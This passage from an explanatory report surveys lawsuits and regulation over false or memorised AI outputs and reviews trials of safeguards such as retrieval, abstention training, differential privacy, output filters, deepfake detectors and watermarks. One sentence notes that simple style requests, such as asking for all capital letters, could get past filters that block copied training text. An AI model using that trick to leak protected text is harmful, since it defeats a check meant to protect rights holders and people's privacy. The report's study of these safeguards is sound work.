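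Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to have lost money. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the firm they had cancelled contracts because Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court.

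That decision concerned only which court should hear the case. The state court would still have to decide how many of the cancellations the false claim caused. If it treats Wolf River as a private figure instead of a public figure, negligence may be enough to prove fault.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court has gone further than any of these American courts. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). Searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. The model had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

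Under German law, someone who wants a court to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault. The main question was whether the overview was Google's own statement. Google compared the overview to search results. German courts generally hold a search engine responsible for those only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The court rejected the comparison because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source the overview cited didn't mention the publisher.

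Google also argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if listeners could check it, and compared the overview to a headline that many people read without the article. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source. Another, practical reason to hold Google responsible was that the publisher couldn't have sued the linked websites, because they had never made the claims.

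The publisher had notified Google by email and then through its online form, so the court might have reached the same result under a rule that made Google liable only after a warning. The order is also narrower than an award of damages, and the publisher didn't have to show that it had lost customers. Google faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. It told reporters that it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

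The Munich and Georgia rulings therefore differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. Without proof of fault, it is easier to justify making a company correct an error than making it pay damages for every error.

### A false murder conviction

Data protection law offers another route that doesn't depend on lost income or a damaged reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. All of this was false, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the story was set. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so ChatGPT could have guessed it by chance, though it is less likely to have guessed both details correctly.

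noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. noyb argues that a warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy this duty. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

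Whether a regulator can demand this is undecided. Deleting the saved conversation would be easy, but it wouldn't change the model's weights. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT has become less likely to repeat the story since it gained web search. If the regulator treats adding web search as a reasonable step, OpenAI might not have to do much more.

noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, so that Norway could handle the complaint itself. By June 2025 the Irish regulator had nevertheless become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

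### Lyrics, photographs and copies in the weights

In two copyright cases in November 2025, courts in Munich and London came to different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and the models reproduced much of the text in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular text, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

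The Munich court that later ruled on AI Overviews rejected both arguments. The matches were too long and close to be chance, so the lyrics had to be stored in the model's weights in some form. Under EU law, a reproduction can take any form, so it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as numbers that nobody could read directly. The court also found that the exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because it permits copies made to analyse works, and a model that can output a song's lyrics contains the work itself. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because the prompts had contributed so little to it.

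In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced. Its remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

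The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy or had once contained one. Getty didn't claim that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because it would have infringed copyright if Stability had made it in the UK. The judge disagreed, and Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over imitations of its watermarks.

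The courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that a model had output particular texts, while the London court ruled on a model that both sides accepted didn't store the works. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do better than Getty did.

The London judgment did not find that image models never memorize. An early version of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 gigabytes, or about two bytes for each of the roughly two billion images it was trained on. It can't have stored them all, but it could have stored a few that appeared many times, just as Llama 3.1 70B stored a *Harry Potter* novel but very little of most other books.

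OpenAI had the right to appeal the Munich judgment. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### When a model counts as personal data

Privacy regulators have also considered whether language models contain personal data. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but it still applies to personal data used in training or typed in by users. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in December 2024.

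In the board's opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of a person in the training set, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would bring out such data, whether or not the user meant them to. The board says regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and look at the developer's documents and its tests of the model's resistance to attacks.

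This makes the assumptions behind an extraction test legally important. Maricato's test, for example, gave the model the text immediately before each missing detail, so a regulator would have to decide whether a real attacker is likely to have that text. A low average extraction rate wouldn't be conclusive either, because the board's legal test applies to each person whose data was used.

The developer is mainly responsible for showing that its model is anonymous. A company that deploys somebody else's model should also make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer broke the law, regulators can fine it or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. But if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. The opinion guides regulators and doesn't rule on any particular model.

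Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI that same month. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, told people too little about it, failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 leak of users' data, and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

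A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so it would be wrong to cite the fine as proof of a violation, as many older articles do. The annulment concerned one regulator's decision against one company, so it isn't a general approval of training on personal data. Neither the Italian case nor South Korea's penalty over Lee Luda tested whether a model's weights contain personal data.

### Who has to label generated content

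The EU's AI Act divides the duty to label content between providers, which develop a system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. The dates include the EU's 2026 changes.

| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, sound, images and video so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
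| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The last duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has checked it. For obviously artistic or satirical deepfakes, a discreet notice is enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

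A fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice will ignore the duty to disclose that the recording is artificial. The provider's duty to mark generated audio could still help, because the recording is supposed to carry the mark whatever the user intends, but only if the fraudster uses a generator that complies.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The companies that generate the content must label it, and online platforms must check for the hidden labels.

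### Laws on copied voices and faces

The United States has no general federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create one. Existing laws cover particular uses:

- Intimate images: the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
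- Automated calls: since February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has treated AI voices as "artificial" under an older law, so callers generally need consent.
- Performers: Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice as well as their name and image. California restricts contracts that let a studio replace an actor's work with a replica.

Most of these duties fall on whoever makes or publishes the imitation. Tennessee's law, unusually, also covers developers, but only if their tool's main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. It would probably not cover a general voice generator that somebody misuses. In 2025 Italy made it a crime to spread deepfakes that cause a person unjust harm, which also applies to the user.

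Laws on political deepfakes face an additional obstacle because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content. Minnesota's law has lasted longer. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that an appeals court allowed a politician to challenge the law but refused to suspend it in the meantime because she had waited 16 months to ask. The refusal did not depend on a finding that the law is constitutional.

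Prosecutors and regulators often rely on laws that were not written for AI. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. State prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, although he admitted arranging the calls.

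## Trials of safeguards

Trials of a safeguard need to report both how many errors or leaks it prevents and what users lose, because a safeguard that made an assistant decline every question would remove its correct answers along with its false ones. Many trials report only one of these. Some common advice, such as checking a suspicious call by calling back on a known number, seems never to have been tested in a controlled trial.

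### Retrieval

Giving a model documents to answer from usually produces more right answers, but not always fewer false ones. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two small open models on four sets of factual questions. With retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6%, and its share of false answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama 3.1 8B also gave more right answers, but its share of false answers stayed at about 54% because it declined to answer less often.

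*Sufficient Context* (2024) found the same tendency in larger models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% when retrieval was added. The models often answered even when the documents didn't contain enough information, perhaps because any relevant-looking text made them more confident.

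Newer models haven't clearly overcome this. *WildSEEK* (2026) found that switching on search did not meaningfully improve factuality in three models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Models still need search for recent facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna got only 24 of 103 questions right without it. But a model can search without opening any of the pages it finds, or cite a page that contradicts its answer. Legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated at rates of up to 33% in a study cited by *SoK* (2026).

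Retrieval can also bring in bad sources, and NewsGuard blames these for the rise in false claims after chatbots gained web search. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The sources may not have caused the failures, since the falsehoods that are hardest to debunk may also have the least independent coverage. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer, though he based this on experience rather than a trial.

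### Abstention

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it to. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, only ten of which were answerable from the supplied text. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut GPT-4o's rate of unsupported answers from 30% to zero, but GPT-4o also declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few answerable questions, the true share it would decline could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

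Hintsanen also tried an automatic check that blocked answers if they varied between attempts or had little in common with the supplied text. It let through all ten good answers. It also let GPT-4o answer seven of the ten questions on which two sources contradicted each other, because the model used the same source on every attempt.

Training can work better than instructions, depending on the method. R-Tuning teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer in earlier attempts. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions and averaged the results, counting abstentions separately from right and wrong answers.

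| Training | Right | False | Right, with retrieval | False, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| For accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without retrieval, R-Tuning reduced false answers by 20 points but also reduced right answers by 12, while TruthRL reduced false answers by 33 points and right answers by about one. For a developer, the fairest comparison is probably with training for accuracy. Compared with that training, TruthRL with retrieval gave 29 points fewer false answers and 8 points fewer right ones. That result is better for most users, though TruthRL would rank lower on accuracy alone.

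Withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions a model answers falsely, so a drop in that share doesn't show that the model abstains on the right questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe two imaginary models. The first attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer false answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered.

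Researchers trained three small models for accuracy alone, then used a separate classifier to estimate from each model's internal signals whether an answer was right. They withheld answers when the classifier's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The improvement is small, but the threshold is easy to change after training, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different settings. By contrast, retraining with different rewards barely changed how often TruthRL's models answered.

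According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the original models had been wrong on about 84% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, so roughly one abstention in six replaced a right answer. A better classifier can reduce this loss, and the one that Nguyen and colleagues built cut mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Both classifiers need access to the model's internal signals, which a firm renting a commercial model doesn't usually have. The firm can instead generate several answers and check whether they agree, but it has to pay for each one.

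### Checking answers against sources

Another safeguard checks each claim in a model's answer against the retrieved documents and repairs the unsupported ones. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a version that could rewrite claims reduced the share of answers judged hallucinatory by 28 percentage points when a Qwen model was the judge, 21 points with Llama and 1.5 points with Gemma. After the repairs, Qwen still flagged 65% of the answers and Gemma 98%.

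Because the judges differed this much, the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The judges found fewer hallucinations when unsupported claims were deleted than when they were rewritten, but deletion also removed some good material. In one case, a claim combined an unsupported date with a supported detail, and deletion removed both.

### Removing duplicates from training data

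Models memorize repeated text most readily, so developers can reduce leaks of training data by removing duplicates before training. In 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy in predicting new text. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a sequence present ten times in the training data appeared in models' output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence present once.

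Deduplication can't protect a detail that appears only once. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned small models on text containing phone numbers, then gave them the text before each number. Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed over 94% of the numbers that appeared five times and 44.8% of those that appeared once. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once. Removing duplicate documents also doesn't remove the repeats of a phone number that appears in 50 different emails.

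### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record, including one that appears only once. For any set of possible outputs, it requires that

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record + δ

and the same with "with" and "without" exchanged. Here ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. During training, the developer limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment.

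Suppose a private phone number appears once in the training data. A model that had never seen the number would have a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing its seven unknown digits. Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, training on the number could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10 million.

Google's VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, is the largest test of differential privacy in a language model's full pre-training. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount.

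The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it essentially can't provide a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. Someone whose address appears on 30 web pages therefore gets much less protection. The same document could also appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor rises to e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection.

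The loss of ability is substantial. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without this protection. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a description, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. Google says VaultGemma is about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. This comparison is fair overall, though GPT-2, from 2019, did better on HellaSwag (47.9%) and worse on TriviaQA (6.0%). Sinha and McKenna add that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches of data than usual, so the same amount of computing produces a less capable model.

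Models that haven't learned a fact tend to make something up instead of abstaining. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of claims were supported for VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. The two Gemma models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

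Their fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner comparison because it used one model, GPT-J 6B. On articles about AI, the share of supported claims fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The added noise seems to spread the model's probability over more words, including wrong ones. In another test, GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts at ε = 13 or below even after 900 repetitions. That threshold doesn't apply to VaultGemma, whose very large batches reduce the effect of the noise, but it illustrates why differential privacy impairs learning more when there is little data.

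The trade-off may be more attractive to companies that fine-tune on sensitive text. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical text made a model noticeably better at predicting its training documents than comparable new ones. With differential privacy, this difference almost disappeared. The model did worse on medical questions, but most of the decline came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the noise that differential privacy adds.

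Google doesn't seem to have released a successor to VaultGemma. The 2026 posts on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page cover subjects such as private learning from data on users' devices. VaultGemma remains evidence that the method works at a small scale, but nobody has shown that developers could use it throughout a leading assistant's training with acceptable trade-offs.

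### Filters on output

An output filter compares a model's output with protected text before the user sees it and blocks any match. It requires no retraining and can stop long word-for-word copies. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that prevented every exact match above a set length, and found that the model still leaked slightly altered training text. Simple requests for a different style, such as all capital letters, could get around this kind of filter.

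Paraphrase is harder to block than exact copying because it reveals the same information in different words. A filter might stop the sentence "Maria Lopez was admitted for depression on 4 May" but miss "In early May, Ms Lopez went into hospital with depression". Filters that look for names and numbers can also miss leaks, since a model can write a phone number in words. A stricter filter would catch more of these variations but also block more harmless answers.

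### Protecting prompts and documents

Training a model with differential privacy protects its training data but not the prompts users later type. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 this way and then tried to match the model's internal signals to the prompts that had produced them. The match was correct for all 1,500 new prompts, even at ε = 2. Someone who can read a provider's servers could therefore gain access to users' prompts even if the provider trained the model privately.

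Shorter retention is mostly advice, but it reduces how much a thief can copy. A five-year log of a regular user's chats holds about 60 times as much as a 30-day log. This only works if the provider follows its own policy, however, and in the Dragos experiment some thieves obtained prompts marked for no retention.

Researchers have tested redaction software, which replaces names and numbers with placeholders before text is sent to a model, and found gaps in its protection. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could often still infer personal details, such as where people lived, after a commercial tool had anonymised their posts. Redaction also removes information the assistant may need, so it works badly for a letter about a family dispute, though well for a spreadsheet formula.

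Access limits are more dependable if the search tool enforces them before it fetches a document than if the model is told to keep the document secret, because the model can't repeat a salary spreadsheet it never received. An assistant's answers can also reveal something about documents it uses but doesn't display. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, worked out from a service's answers whether a particular text was among the examples it retrieved, sometimes when they had only a paraphrase of the text. Combining the answers to several prompts substantially reduced the leak from one of their two attacks.

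Canaries have the strongest field evidence of these measures, although they don't prevent leaks. Dragos used them to find three breaches that the providers had missed. An ordinary company can also afford to plant a few in its own documents and prompts.

### Detectors and marks of origin

Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both cloned and genuine calls. Among 100,000 calls, it catches 95 of the 100 clones but also raises an alarm for 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. About 2% of its 5,090 alarms are true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to misjudge fewer than one genuine call in 1,000.

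A bank could get the same improvement from an unchanged detector by using it only on calls that request an urgent payment to a new account. If one in 20 of those calls were cloned, half the alarms would be true.

Even an accuracy of 95% may be optimistic. Müller and Choong's detector came close to it overall but did worse on fakes from generators built like language models. The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* used fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 48% lower on it for audio and 50% lower for video than on older benchmarks, using a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake.

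Watermarks remove some of the guesswork from identifying AI-generated text because the generator adds them itself. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, slightly changes a model's word choices to create a pattern that software can recognise. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, published in 2024, users rated the quality of watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Heavy editing or translation weakens the pattern, and short answers may contain too few words to show it.

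Content Credentials, a standard that many technology companies support, attach a signed record of where a file came from. The record helps viewers only if platforms preserve and display it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

A mark can show that content is AI-generated, but a missing mark proves very little, because fraudsters can choose a generator that adds none even where the law requires labelling. Marks are therefore more useful for tracing careless or honest uses of AI than for exposing a deepfake of a chief executive.

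### Training, login methods and call-backs

Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training in an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Employees who were trained after falling for a simulated phishing email fell for later ones only 1.7 percentage points less often than employees who weren't given this training. Having recently completed the annual security course made no detectable difference.

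The warnings in the automated phone call experiment had a much larger effect, but those volunteers read them just before the calls. A reminder on the payment screen might therefore work better than a course taken months earlier, though that would need its own trial.

The evidence for phishing-resistant login is much stronger. A security key or passkey signs each login for one particular website, so a fake site can't use what it receives to log in to the real one, even if the employee is deceived. In a 2019 study, Google found that text message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks on accounts and security keys blocked all of them. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the attacks predate today's models, but a key works the same way however well the phishing email is written.

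An attack in 2022 was a good test of security keys outside the laboratory. Fraudsters sent text messages to employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers still couldn't get in, because Cloudflare also required a security key. Similar messages led to a breach at the company Twilio at about the same time.

A security key can't stop an employee who has logged in properly from sending money to a fraudster, as an employee at Arup did. The usual advice is to end the call and ring the person back on a number from the company's own records. The evidence for this consists of individual cases. In 2024, a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the chief executive which book he had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. A personal question is a weaker check than a call-back, since a fraudster may have researched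 the answer.

A call-back doesn't depend on how good the clone is, because the fraudster would also have to control the real person's phone. This holds only if the number comes from a source other than the caller. In the fake-lawyer case, in which a Rhode Island bank lost $2.68 million, an employee who had rung the law firm's published number could have asked the real lawyer about the deal. A call-back that takes five minutes of staff time at $50 an hour costs about $4, so a company could make roughly 640,000 of them for the amount the bank lost.
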